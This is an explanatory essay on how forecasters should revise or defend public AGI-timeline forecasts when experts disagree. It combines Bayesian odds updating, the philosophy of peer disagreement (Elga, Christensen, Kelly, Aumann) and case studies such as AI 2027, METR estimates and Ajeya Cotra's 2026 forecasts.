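# How forecasters should update or defend their forecasts in public when experts disagree

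## What a forecaster states, and what a challenge can change

A public forecast is a probability or a date that someone has published under their name. On a contested question, someone well informed will eventually say the forecast is wrong, and the forecaster must then decide what should change and what to say. Philosophers who study disagreement, psychologists who study forecasting and people who forecast the arrival of advanced AI have each worked on parts of this problem.

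Suppose a forecaster writes "60% by 2035", meaning a 60% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by the end of 2035. AGI here means AI at least as good as people at nearly all cognitive work. An expert replies that this is far too high. The expert may well be right, but the reply is hard to act on. The expert's own estimate could be 40% or 2%, and the fault could lie in the forecaster's facts, her reasoning or only her number.

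### Credences, odds and dates

The 60% is a credence, the probability a person gives to a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. It usually comes from a probability distribution, which spreads 100% over the possible arrival years and "never". Say she gives 9% to 2030, more than to any other year, and 40% to everything after 2035, and her running total passes 50% during 2034. Then 2030 is her modal year, the year she thinks most likely, and 2034 is her median date, by which she gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived.

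"Most likely 2030", "even odds by 2034" and "60% by 2035" all describe the same distribution. A critic who has heard only the first may think the forecaster predicts AGI in 2030, although she gives that year only a 9% chance. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* (2025), their scenario in which AI overtakes people during 2027, to prevent this misreading. They explained that 2027 had been the year they considered most likely, and that their medians were somewhat later.

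Revising a credence is easiest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 60% is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Evidence enters through its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem then comes down to one multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the expert points to a large new study in which AI systems fail at most research tasks longer than an hour. The forecaster judges that such a result had a 20% chance if AGI is coming by 2035 and a 60% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.6, or 1/3. Her odds therefore fall from 1.5 to 0.5, which is a probability of 0.5/1.5, or about 33%.

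The same study would take somebody at 90% down to 75%, and somebody at 10% down to less than 4%. Two people can therefore agree on how strong a piece of evidence is and still be far apart after counting it. She would also get the wrong answer if she multiplied twice for the same evidence. If the expert's low opinion rests on that study, she can't give full weight to both.

The effect on her median date is less obvious, because it depends on how she has spread the probability after 2035. With 33% now falling before the end of that year, she needs another 17 points to reach 50%, which is about a quarter of the remaining 67%. She may reach 50% by 2038 if the remaining probability is bunched soon after 2035, but it could take until the 2050s if she has spread it over a century. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, made a related point when a reader asked whether another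 year of data would narrow its forecasts. It said that evidence for later arrival might leave the forecasters less certain of the date, because it pushes probability into a long right tail.

Readers can also run the formula backwards to estimate how strong a forecaster judged new evidence to be. In late November 2026 Inc. Russia, a business news site, reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, amid a run of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics that were still partly unchecked. His odds rose from 1 to about 1.86. Taken as a Bayesian update, the change implies that he judged the new evidence to be a little under twice as probable if AGI arrives by 2028 as if it doesn't. An expert who disagrees can dispute that ratio more easily than a remark that things are moving fast.

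### What can change

A challenge may change a forecaster's argument (the reasons offered for the forecast), a model's output (the number it calculates from given inputs), the forecaster's credence (how probable they think the outcome is), or the stated conclusion (the sentence they publicly stand behind). Each can change without the others, as the AI Futures Project's own updates show, but people in these disputes often treat all four as one.

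The AI Futures Project's original model estimated when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It based this estimate on time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes at a given success rate. In August 2026 the group conceded that nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to that milestone, or whether any finite one would. It added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on how much AI speeds up engineers and one based on AI company revenue. This was a large change to the argument and the model, but the forecast dates moved only slightly earlier because all three methods gave similar results.

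A forecaster's credence can also differ from the output of the model that informs it. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, recalled in the same update that an earlier model had predicted the superhuman coder (an AI that does any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, faster and more cheaply) for December 2028. His own median was 2030, because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found. His colleague Brendan Halstead thought the newer model's 70% probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and gave 60% himself.

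If a critic finds a bug that shifts the model's output by two years, Lifland's credence should not necessarily move by two years, because he had already allowed for bugs. That allowance should count only if he published it before the critic found the bug, since anyone can claim afterwards to have expected one.

The stated conclusion implies a probability threshold, often a vague one. If the imagined forecaster drops from 60% to 33%, she has to withdraw "AGI by 2035 is more likely than not", but she can still say "AGI by 2035 is a serious possibility", on any ordinary reading of "serious". An onlooker who knows only the second statement may think that she ignored the expert.

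### What a challenge brings

How much a forecaster should change any part of a forecast depends on what the expert who challenges it offers. The expert may present a new fact, point out an error, judge the same evidence differently, or disagree without giving a reason.

A forecaster enters a new fact directly into the odds formula, or into the model if there is one. In autumn 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted these figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at under 4%.

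A result that improbable is a reason to doubt the model, but the new credence depends on how probable the result was under early arrival compared with late arrival. Lifland and colleagues addressed this by keeping only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate. Those runs had a median of February 2027 for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

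New facts can also point in the other direction. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google had released about AI use inside the two companies. He found that AI reached 80% success on real work tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 to 41 times longer. A forecaster can accept those task lengths and still deny that they are much use for predicting 2028, so Naam's challenge is partly a fact and partly a judgement about which measure matters.

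Errors should be corrected no matter who finds them, but a correction need not change anyone's credence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a long-running survey of AI experts. After the survey launched, critics pointed out that the institute had misreported a question that asked panelists to predict other people's judgement. The institute revised its report, but the panelists' answers stayed the same because the error was in the public description of them.

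People also judged the METR estimate differently. Lifland and colleagues concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance under 50%, "but not so far under". He had earlier written, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that METR's findings moved him only a little because he had already made the large updates based on the companies' statements about themselves. The same report can have a likelihood ratio close to 1 for a reader who had believed those statements and far from 1 for a reader who had discounted them. Naam disputed the cause of the acceleration, but not the acceleration itself, citing economists who find that rising spending and other inputs explain much of it.

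Sometimes the expert disagrees without giving reasons, but the disagreement is still some evidence. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains why in a footnote: if nobody at the AI companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then, so the fact that some researchers there do expect it must count a little in its favour. Philosophers' theories of peer disagreement try to settle how much a bare opinion should count when the person who holds it knows as much as the forecaster.

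### Why AI timelines are a hard test

AI timelines, forecasts of when AI will reach stated levels of ability, make every part of this harder, starting with definitions. The Automated Coder and the superhuman AI researcher are different milestones, and the AI Futures Project has a third, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecasting site Metaculus uses another definition of AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticized that definition as too strict, because it includes robotics, which lags, and also too loose, because a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. When Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to construct a version of the claim precise enough to turn out false before arguing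 against it.

A forecast can also depend on unstated conditions. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and its forecasters had not all made the same assumption. Its forecasts are now conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. An expert who expects heavy regulation could call such a date absurdly early without disagreeing with the forecast, because the expert is assuming slower development.

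Outcomes can also take years to arrive, so forecasters fall back on interim scores. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, noted that the Metaculus forecast for strong AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 over about a year, though neither date could yet be checked. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) had underestimated progress, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Scores like these are useful, but many of them rest on benchmarks,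 and Naam disputes whether benchmarks track real work.

People also act on these numbers while the outcome is still open. 80,000 Hours reviews them because it advises people on careers, and Lifland and colleagues followed their new dates directly with a call for an industry-wide pause. Forecasters therefore have reasons to care how people will react to a number. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of Google DeepMind, has acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). An outsider can't easily tell how much of such a statement is credence and how much is advocacy.

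### The spread of forecasts in 2026

The most distant dates below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They then gave the year in which they expected that agreement, assuming it happened.

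| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, by agreement of the panel | 80% before 2100; median 2050 | Median year assumes arrival before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; median 2047 | The same |
| AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Medians: Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | Unclear at the time |
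| Hassabis, in Tom's Guide | October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 | None |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | The same |
| thezvi | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 | None |
| Legg, in Inc. Russia | Late November 2026 | AGI | 65% by 2028 | None |

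The experts' date of 2050 is easy to misquote because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees or agrees only after 2100. Assuming the panel agrees by 2100, the experts put a 25% chance on arrival by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Someone who held exactly these median views would give AGI only a 20% chance (0.8 × 0.25) of arriving by 2039, and would not reach an unconditional 50% until some time between 2050 and 2065.

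Different definitions explain less of the gap than one might expect. TED-AI is about as demanding as the survey's AGI, and Lifland and colleagues give it 35–65% before 2028, while the median panelist reaches 20% only eleven years later. Some of the difference comes from the condition that nobody deliberately slows development, and some from the panel answering half a year before METR's estimate. The panel may also have underestimated near-term progress. Its experts' median forecast for the longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open. None of this looks large enough to explain a gap of two decades, so most of it is probably real disagreement about how quickly gains on measured tasks turn into AI that can do people's jobs.

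## How far an expert's disagreement should move a credence

Suppose the forecaster who gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2035 learns that an expert gives it 20%, but hears nothing about the expert's reasons. She considers the expert her epistemic peer, meaning about as well informed as she is and about as likely to be right on this question. She could split the difference and move to 40%. She could also stay near 60% because she has examined the evidence and trusts her reading of it. Philosophers have defended both answers. Which is better depends partly on how much the expert knows that she doesn't, and she can't tell that from the 20% alone.

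### The case for equal weight

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) argues that a person should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as her own. Elga imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races without learning the results. Suppose that whenever they disagree, one of them is 70% confident that she is right. After enough disagreements, she would have to conclude that she has the better record and so is the better judge, although she has only compared her verdicts with her friend's. Elga finds that absurd, and the same argument applies to any confidence above 50%.

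Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, reached much the same view using the example of a restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each diner's share, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Neither is more tired or has drunk more than the other. Christensen thinks each should now find the two answers about equally likely. He likewise thinks that if two meteorologists with equal records study the same data and arrive at a 55% and a 45% chance of rain, each should move towards the other's forecast.

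Both examples rest on a principle about independence. Christensen thinks that someone judging which side has probably made the mistake should set aside her own reasoning on the disputed question. Our forecaster can't argue that because the evidence supports 60% and the expert says 20%, the expert must have misread the evidence, since anyone could use that argument to dismiss any critic.

A forecaster can still dismiss some answers under this principle. If the friend at dinner says each share is $450, more than the whole bill, Christensen would barely change his mind. Checking a share against the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the friend has evidently skipped the check. Similarly, a forecaster could reasonably discount an expert whose probabilities for successive decades add up to 130%.

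Elga's full statement of the view is more flexible than its name suggests. When a person discovers a disagreement, her probability that she is right should equal the probability she would have given, before thinking the question through, to being right if a disagreement arose in these circumstances. If she already expected her friend to be the mistaken one in 80% of their disagreements on very hot days, and today is very hot, she can be 80% confident that she is right. If she considered her friend the better judge, she should move more than halfway toward the friend's view. Christensen uses this last case to argue that equals should split the difference. A doctor who is 65% confident in one diagnosis, and whose slightly more reliable colleague is 65% confident in the other, should treat the patient for the colleague's diagnosis. If the colleague's slight advantage moves the doctor past the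 midpoint, it would be odd for him to stop well short of it when the two are equally reliable.

### Whether the original evidence still counts

Kelly (2011) objects in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that the equal weight view makes the evidence irrelevant once people have compared opinions. In one of his cases, two people with the same evidence give a hypothesis 80% and 20%, and the evidence supports 20%. The equal weight view would move both to 50%. Kelly agrees that both should move, but he doesn't see why they should move equally far when only one of them misread the evidence. In another case, the evidence supports 30%, and two people who have both misread it hold 70% and 90%. Once they split the difference, the equal weight view implies that 80% is reasonable for them to believe.

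Kelly had earlier taken a stronger position, that someone who has judged the evidence correctly may keep her belief unchanged whatever her peers think. Christensen quotes this view and disputes it with the example of a diner who calculates $43 while his 17 companions, all expert calculators, get $45. He argues that the diner would be grossly irrational to stay fully confident, even if $43 happened to be correct.

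By 2011 Kelly too had rejected the idea that someone who has reasoned correctly may give her peers' opinions no weight. He describes a mathematician who finds a valid proof and shows it to colleagues one at a time, taking care that they don't influence each other. They all tell her it is unsound. Kelly thinks she should become less certain, even though she is right. On his "total evidence view", the original evidence and the opinions both count, in proportions that vary from case to case. A valid proof can outweigh one colleague's doubts, but as more peers give their opinions, those opinions count for more and the original evidence counts for less.

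Kelly's view is hard to apply because a person who misread the evidence feels just as sure as one who read it correctly. Still, it gives a forecaster a reason to go back over the evidence before she moves. It also implies that she should usually move a long way when an expert disagrees with her about AI timelines, because nobody has anything like a proof there. The reactions to METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress showed that careful readers can differ widely over how much weight a single report deserves. When evidence is that open to interpretation, Kelly's view and equal weight lead to similar updates.

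### What an expert's number reveals

In most of the philosophers' examples, both people have the same evidence. Real experts usually have different evidence, and each expert's credence summarizes what that expert has seen. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that two people must have the same credence in a claim, even if their evidence is quite different, when two conditions hold. The first is that they started with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either saw any evidence. The second is that their current credences are common knowledge, meaning that each knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

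Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people treat every bias as equally likely, and then each privately sees one toss. One sees heads and gives a 2/3 chance of heads on the next toss, while the other sees tails and gives 1/3. Once they tell each other their numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

He then changes the example so that neither person knows how many tosses the other has seen. Someone who has seen one head and someone who has seen three heads and a tail both arrive at 2/3, so a listener who hears "2/3" can't tell whether it is based on one toss or four. The combined probability depends on that number. If the person at 2/3 has seen one head and the person at 1/3 has seen one head and three tails, their five tosses together give a probability of 3/7, or 43%, which is closer to the 1/3 of the person who has seen more tosses. A forecaster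 who hears "20%" from an expert has the same problem until she asks how much evidence the expert has.

People can also reach agreement by repeating their credences, as a variation on another of Aumann's examples shows. Anna and Ben consider the claim that a four-sided die has landed on 1 or 4. Anna is told only whether the number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Ben only whether it is 4. Each knows what kind of information the other has. The die has landed on 1.

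1. Anna announces 50%. Ben learns nothing, because she would have said the same if the number were high.
2. Ben knows that the number is 1, 2 or 3, so he announces 33%.
3. Anna announces 50% again. Had she known the number to be high, Ben's 33% would have ruled out the 4, and she would have dropped to zero. Ben can now tell that the number is low.
4. Ben moves to 50%.

Ben changes his mind because Anna didn't change hers. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that this kind of exchange always ends in agreement if the two people share a prior and each could have learned only finitely many things. The paper also shows that, for any number of rounds, there is a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting numbers until they agree in the last round.

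Two forecasters who compare only their probabilities may also agree on a worse number than they would have reached by sharing their evidence. Suppose Anna sees how one fair coin landed, Ben sees how another landed, and the claim is that the two coins match. Both say 50%, and hearing the other's number gives neither a reason to change. If they told each other what they had seen, they would know whether the coins match.

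Forecasters who keep disagreeing in public must be violating at least one of Aumann's assumptions. They may have started from different priors, although Aumann cites the economist John Harsanyi, who held that different probabilities should come only from different information. Aumann admitted that people who respect each other's opinions do disagree heartily, and suggested that each may suspect the other of systematic errors in reasoning or of disregarding unwelcome information. The expert may also be stating a number he doesn't quite believe. A forecaster should try to find out which of these applies, because she should move much less towards an expert she has good reason to think is biased than towards one who has merely seen different data.

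### Three ways to combine two credences

A forecaster who wants a single number from her 60% and the expert's 20% can take the plain average, which is 40%. She can also work in odds, where 60% is 1.5 and 20% is 0.25. The geometric mean of the odds is the square root of their product:

√(1.5 × 0.25) ≈ 0.61, or 38%

A third rule multiplies the odds without taking the root, which gives odds of 0.375, or a probability of 27%. Easwaran and colleagues (2016) defended a rule of this kind in *Updating on the Credences of Others*.

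| Rule | 60% and 20% | 70% and 80% | 60% and 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 40% | 75% | 31% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 38% | 75% | 15% |
| Multiplied odds | 27% | 90% | 3% |

In the middle column, 70% and 80% combine to give 90%, which is higher than either. The odds are 2.33 and 4, and their product is 9.33, which is a probability of 90%. Multiplying the odds is exactly right if both people started from 50% and then saw independent evidence, meaning that once you know whether the claim is true, learning one person's evidence doesn't help you predict the other's. The result is higher because each person has found separate support for the claim.

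If they shared some other starting point, the product has to be divided by the prior odds:

pooled odds = (her odds × expert's odds) ÷ prior odds

The expert's forecast of 20% may therefore be a reason for her to raise her own, even though hers is already higher at 60%. If they both began at 20%, the expert has learned nothing that moved him, and she should stay at 60%. If they both began at 10%, the expert's evidence has doubled his probability, and the formula raises her forecast to 77%.

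Forecasters of AI mostly read the same benchmark results and company announcements, so they share much of their evidence. Multiplying their odds would count that shared evidence twice. Suppose the forecaster and the expert both update on the study in the previous section, which had a likelihood ratio of 1/3. Her 60% becomes 33% and the expert's 20% becomes about 8%. Multiplying those updated odds gives 4%, but counting the study only once would give 11%.

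With the geometric mean, she gets 17% whether she pools the two opinions before or after the study. With the plain average, she gets 18% if she pools first and 20.5% if she pools last. This small difference is a modest reason to prefer the geometric mean when forecasters expect a steady flow of public evidence. But the geometric mean is also far more sensitive to extreme opinions, as the 2% column shows, so a forecaster who uses it should first check that the expert means 2% and not "very unlikely".

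### What sets the weight

The forecaster can give one side more weight in either average. With the geometric mean, she raises each side's odds to the power of its weight before multiplying. If she gives the expert a quarter of the weight, she ends at 49%, and if she gives him three quarters, she ends at 28%. The choice of weights makes much more difference here than the choice between the two averages.

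Elga offers no method for judging an adviser's competence, because he thinks the answer depends on the subject. A track record is the obvious place to start, provided it covers the same kind of question. Skill at building AI systems is some evidence of skill at predicting when they will reach a given level, but a scored list of past predictions is better evidence. Such scores exist mainly for short-range forecasts. Todd's scoring of superforecasters and AI experts covers 18 months, so it offers little direct evidence about forecasts for 2035. Christensen's independence principle still allows this sort of evidence, because a forecaster can weigh it without assuming that her own date is right.

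A forecaster should treat disagreement differently when only one side has some of the evidence. Elga's example is a weather forecaster who gives rain a 5% chance without knowing that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. You should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopt her 5% or ignore her. Likewise, if our forecaster has read a study that the expert hasn't, she can send it to him and ask for a new number. If an expert has seen unpublished results inside an AI company and can't share them, his bare credence deserves more weight than a peer's would, assuming he is candid.

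Experts also learn from each other. If three experts all say 20% and each has the same weight as the forecaster, the geometric mean takes her from 60% to 28%, compared with 38% for a single expert. If all three took their figure from the same report, she has heard only one opinion and should go back to 38%. Treating them as three opinions is a worse mistake with multiplication, which gives about 2%. Kelly's mathematician consulted her colleagues separately for this reason. Elga accepts that 99 peers should overwhelm one person's judgement, but he specifies that they have assessed the question independently.

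An expert's known leaning matters because an opinion is evidence only to the extent that it varies with the truth. Kelly compares it to litmus paper, which is informative because it turns red in acid and not in other liquids. If a sceptic objects to 90% of early AGI forecasts that turn out wrong and 80% of those that turn out right, his objection has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.9 and lowers a forecaster's credence from 60% to 57%. An objection from someone who objects to 40% of the wrong forecasts and only 10% of the right ones would lower it to 27%. The forecaster should base this adjustment on a leaning that she noticed before the disagreement or can document. Christensen thinks he can discount a friend's opinion that her child is the best violinist in the school because parents in general overrate their children, but he could not do so merely because she disagreed with him.

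### Spinelessness and self-defeat

A common complaint about equal weight is that informed people disagree about nearly every hard question, so someone who gave all their views equal weight would have to suspend judgement on nearly all of those questions.

Elga replies that people have fewer peers than they think. He describes Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of the terminally ill. Even setting aside her reasoning about abortion, Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about this one. She doesn't regard Beth as a peer on abortion, so the equal weight view doesn't require her to move halfway toward Beth's position.

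This works as a defence of the theory, but it would be a bad habit for forecasters. People who expect AGI soon and people who expect it late also disagree about whether benchmark scores reflect performance on real work and how fast companies will adopt AI. If each camp used those disputes to disqualify the other as peers, neither would learn from the other. Resolved predictions are a better test of who counts as a peer, because both camps can check them.

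The complaint is also weaker for credences than for yes-or-no beliefs. Kelly notes that when an agnostic at 50% meets an atheist at 10%, giving both views equal weight moves both people to 30%, which is still a definite opinion. Our forecaster at 40% can defend many claims about 2035.

The other well-known objection is that the equal weight view undermines itself. Weatherson (2013) pointed out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that not everyone believes the view, so anyone who does has to become less confident in it. Christensen has accepted a version of this objection. In *Disagreement*, an interview with 3:16 AM, he said he was significantly less confident in conciliation than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists endorsed it, and joked that he was probably still more confident than the view allows.

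In *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, Bogardus (2009) tries to remove the problem by distinguishing between knowledge from reports and knowledge by direct acquaintance. That may help a philosopher who finds the view plainly true on reflection. A forecaster should be careful with this distinction, because an expert who disagrees can claim to see the truth just as directly.

Those who hold their ground don't face this difficulty. Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, thought disagreement was no good reason for scepticism, even when the disagreement was about that thesis. His position is consistent, but so is a policy of ignoring every critic, so consistency alone isn't a reason to adopt either.

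In practice, a forecaster who doubts the rule should still move, but by less. Suppose she is 70% confident that she should split the difference, at 40%, and 30% confident that she should stay at 60%. A rough compromise is to weight the two answers by her confidence in each, which gives 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 46%, a move of 14 points instead of 20.

Experiments suggest that people are more likely to move too little than too much. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, had participants estimate the dates of historical events, see another person's estimate and then revise their own. The participants gave their own first answers much more weight than the advice. In such studies, people typically move only 20% to 30% of the way towards the adviser, which would take our forecaster from 60% to about 50%. Soll and Larrick (2009), in *Strategies for Revising Judgment*,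 found that this average combines different habits. People often kept their own answer and at other times moved to the midpoint, and they would have been more accurate if they had averaged more often. Historical dates are a much easier subject than AGI, and the advisers were usually no more expert than the people they advised. Still, a forecaster who feels that she has given an expert plenty of weight should probably check how far she moved towards the expert's estimate.

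### Ajeya Cotra's 10%

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, published forecasts for the end of that year. She gave a 10% chance to nearly full automation of AI research and development, meaning that if the leading AI company fired all its technical staff, its progress would slow by less than 25%. A few other forecasters later told her that 10% seemed a bit high, including some she generally considered more bullish on AI timelines than herself.

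How far she should have moved depends on what number her peer meant by "a bit high." If he meant 8%, taking the geometric mean of their odds would have moved her from 10% to 9%, and if he meant 2%, it would have moved her below 5%. If he meant 5%, which seems a fair guess, she would have moved to about 7%. Multiplying the odds, as though everyone had started from 50%, would have given 0.6%. That is much too low, because the forecasters were surely looking at much the same evidence and nobody starts at even odds for something so unusual happening within a year.

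The critics' opinion is more informative because they usually expect AI to arrive earlier than Cotra does, so they have no obvious leaning towards calling her forecast too high. But "more bullish" may refer to their median dates. Someone can be confident that full automation will come by 2029 and still give less than 10% to 2026, so their comment may have gone against their general leaning less than it first appears. Cotra's record offered little help. Her predictions for 2025 overestimated progress on almost every benchmark, which favours the critics slightly, but underestimated annualised AI revenue, which was $30.5 billion rather than the roughly $17 billion she predicted. A move from 10% to 7% looks about right for January.

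In January the longest time horizon at 50% success was a little under five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of December was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15. METR then measured Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at around 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published on 5 March, Cotra wrote that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. On full automation, she wrote that "now ten percent feels like it's in the right ballpark again".

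Returning from 7% to 10% takes a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, which seems modest for a horizon that had more than doubled in under three months. A ratio of 2 would have moved her to 13%, or to 18% if she had never moved down from 10%.

Cotra gave several reasons for caution that would keep the ratio low. The 95% confidence interval for the measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the best models well. She also thought AI systems still had less judgement and creativity than human researchers. Research requires both, so a large surprise about software is a smaller one about research as a whole.

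Some of her revision also came from evidence she could have used in January. She noted that the faster trend since 2024 already implied about 43 hours by the end of the year, well above her median of 24. Correcting for that is a good reason to raise a forecast, but it should count as fixing an error, separately from any update based on the February measurement.

Cotra published no figure for the weeks in between, so the "again" is the only sign that she had gone lower. If she hadn't, an unchanged 10% would imply either that she had learned nothing about automation from a result she found startling, or that she had let the critics' doubts and the new measurement cancel out. The March evidence also doesn't show that the critics had been wrong in January. They could read the same measurement and would have had to raise their own numbers. A critic at 5% who gave it a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would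 have moved to a little over 7%, still below Cotra, and she would have had the same reason as before to take the difference into account. Any figure from 10% to 13% was defensible in March, and the critics' actual numbers would have narrowed that range more than hearing again that her forecast was "a bit high".

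## Reporting your own judgement and your view after deferring to others

Suppose the forecaster who puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 60% gives the expert's 20% equal weight and moves to 40%. She can still honestly report 60% as her independent impression, which takes account of the arguments but not the mere fact that the expert disagrees. Her all-things-considered view, which also allows for the disagreement and the limits of her methods, is 40%. If she publishes only the 40%, readers can't tell whether she found the evidence weak or found it strong and then deferred.

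### How the distinction became a norm

In 2008 Rolf Nelson, a commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias, complained that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before they factor in everyone else's. Finney (2008) responded in *Naming beliefs* that this kind of opinion is more useful to hear than one already adjusted for other people's views, even for majoritarians, who think people should generally adopt the prevailing view. Majoritarians need to know what people think for themselves, because otherwise the majority may consist of people copying one another. According to the EA Forum's *Independent impression*, the name "independent impression" came from Eliezer Yudkowsky.

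Salamon and Rayhawk (2009), in *The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice*, wanted habits of speech that would work like hand-washing, letting accurate beliefs spread but not inaccurate ones, even when nobody knows which are which. They considered a strict rule that people repeat only what they have personally verified, but thought it too restrictive, since people can check very little for themselves. They found it more promising to separate "impressions" from "beliefs", so that people could use each other's evidence without mistaking their own opinions, repeated by others, for confirmation.

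The idea received little further attention until 2017, when Gregory Lewis, defending epistemic modesty, distinguished "credence by my lights" from "credence all things considered". Michael Aird turned the distinction into a set of habits in 2021. He keeps track of both views, reports his own impression even when experts disagree with it, and says which of the two he is giving, but he bases decisions on the all-things-considered view. For example, he found it plausible that an unrecoverable dystopia was more likely than human extinction, but few people who had studied such risks seemed to agree. He let their opinion influence his career choices while continuing to report his own.

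A forecaster can say very briefly which view a forecast reports. In a comment on *Broad Timelines*, an essay in favour of wide probability distributions for AI's arrival, one forecaster warned in a footnote that the stated probabilities might differ slightly from a full view that included deference to others.

### Defending a view you would bet against

Philosophers have a close counterpart to the independent impression. In *Six Roles for Inclination*, Zach Barnett uses "inclination" for the judgement a person reaches by assessing the evidence herself, setting aside other people's opinions on the question. Suppose you work out a sum and get 3, but the answer key says 4. You check three times and still get 3. You should probably believe the answer is 4, although 3 still seems right to you.

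A critic should change a forecaster's independent impression only by changing her own reasoning. If she rechecks a study after an expert objects and finds that she misread a table, her independent impression should change, because she can defend the new number without mentioning the expert. If she defers only because the expert is probably right, her independent impression should stay the same.

Barnett argues that groups can benefit when people report their inclinations. He imagines a five-person logic team that answers by majority vote. The star player, Violet, is right 90% of the time and the other four are right 75% of the time, with independent errors. The team is right about 93% of the time if everyone votes for their own answer, compared with 90% if everyone copies Violet.

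With exactly these figures, one player can copy Violet without lowering the team's accuracy. If a second player copies her, she decides three of the five votes, and accuracy drops to 90%. If Violet were right only 85% of the time, even one copier would reduce accuracy, from about 92% to 90%. The benefit also depends on the players making different mistakes. If Violet is wrong only on problems that everyone else also gets wrong, her teammates may as well copy her.

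Barnett also thinks people can sincerely defend a view they don't believe on balance. His example is Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it predicted you would leave a smaller prize behind. Barnett finds the arguments for taking only the closed box more convincing. But many of the philosophers he most respects would take both, so he probably thinks his own position is less than 50% likely to be right, and he would probably bet against it. He still calls himself a one-boxer because that is the view he can best defend.

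This also lets Barnett answer the complaint that equal weight undermines itself because so many philosophers reject it. He replies that the complaint is an argument from popularity, which can give supporters of equal weight a reason to be less confident but doesn't show them a flaw in the view.

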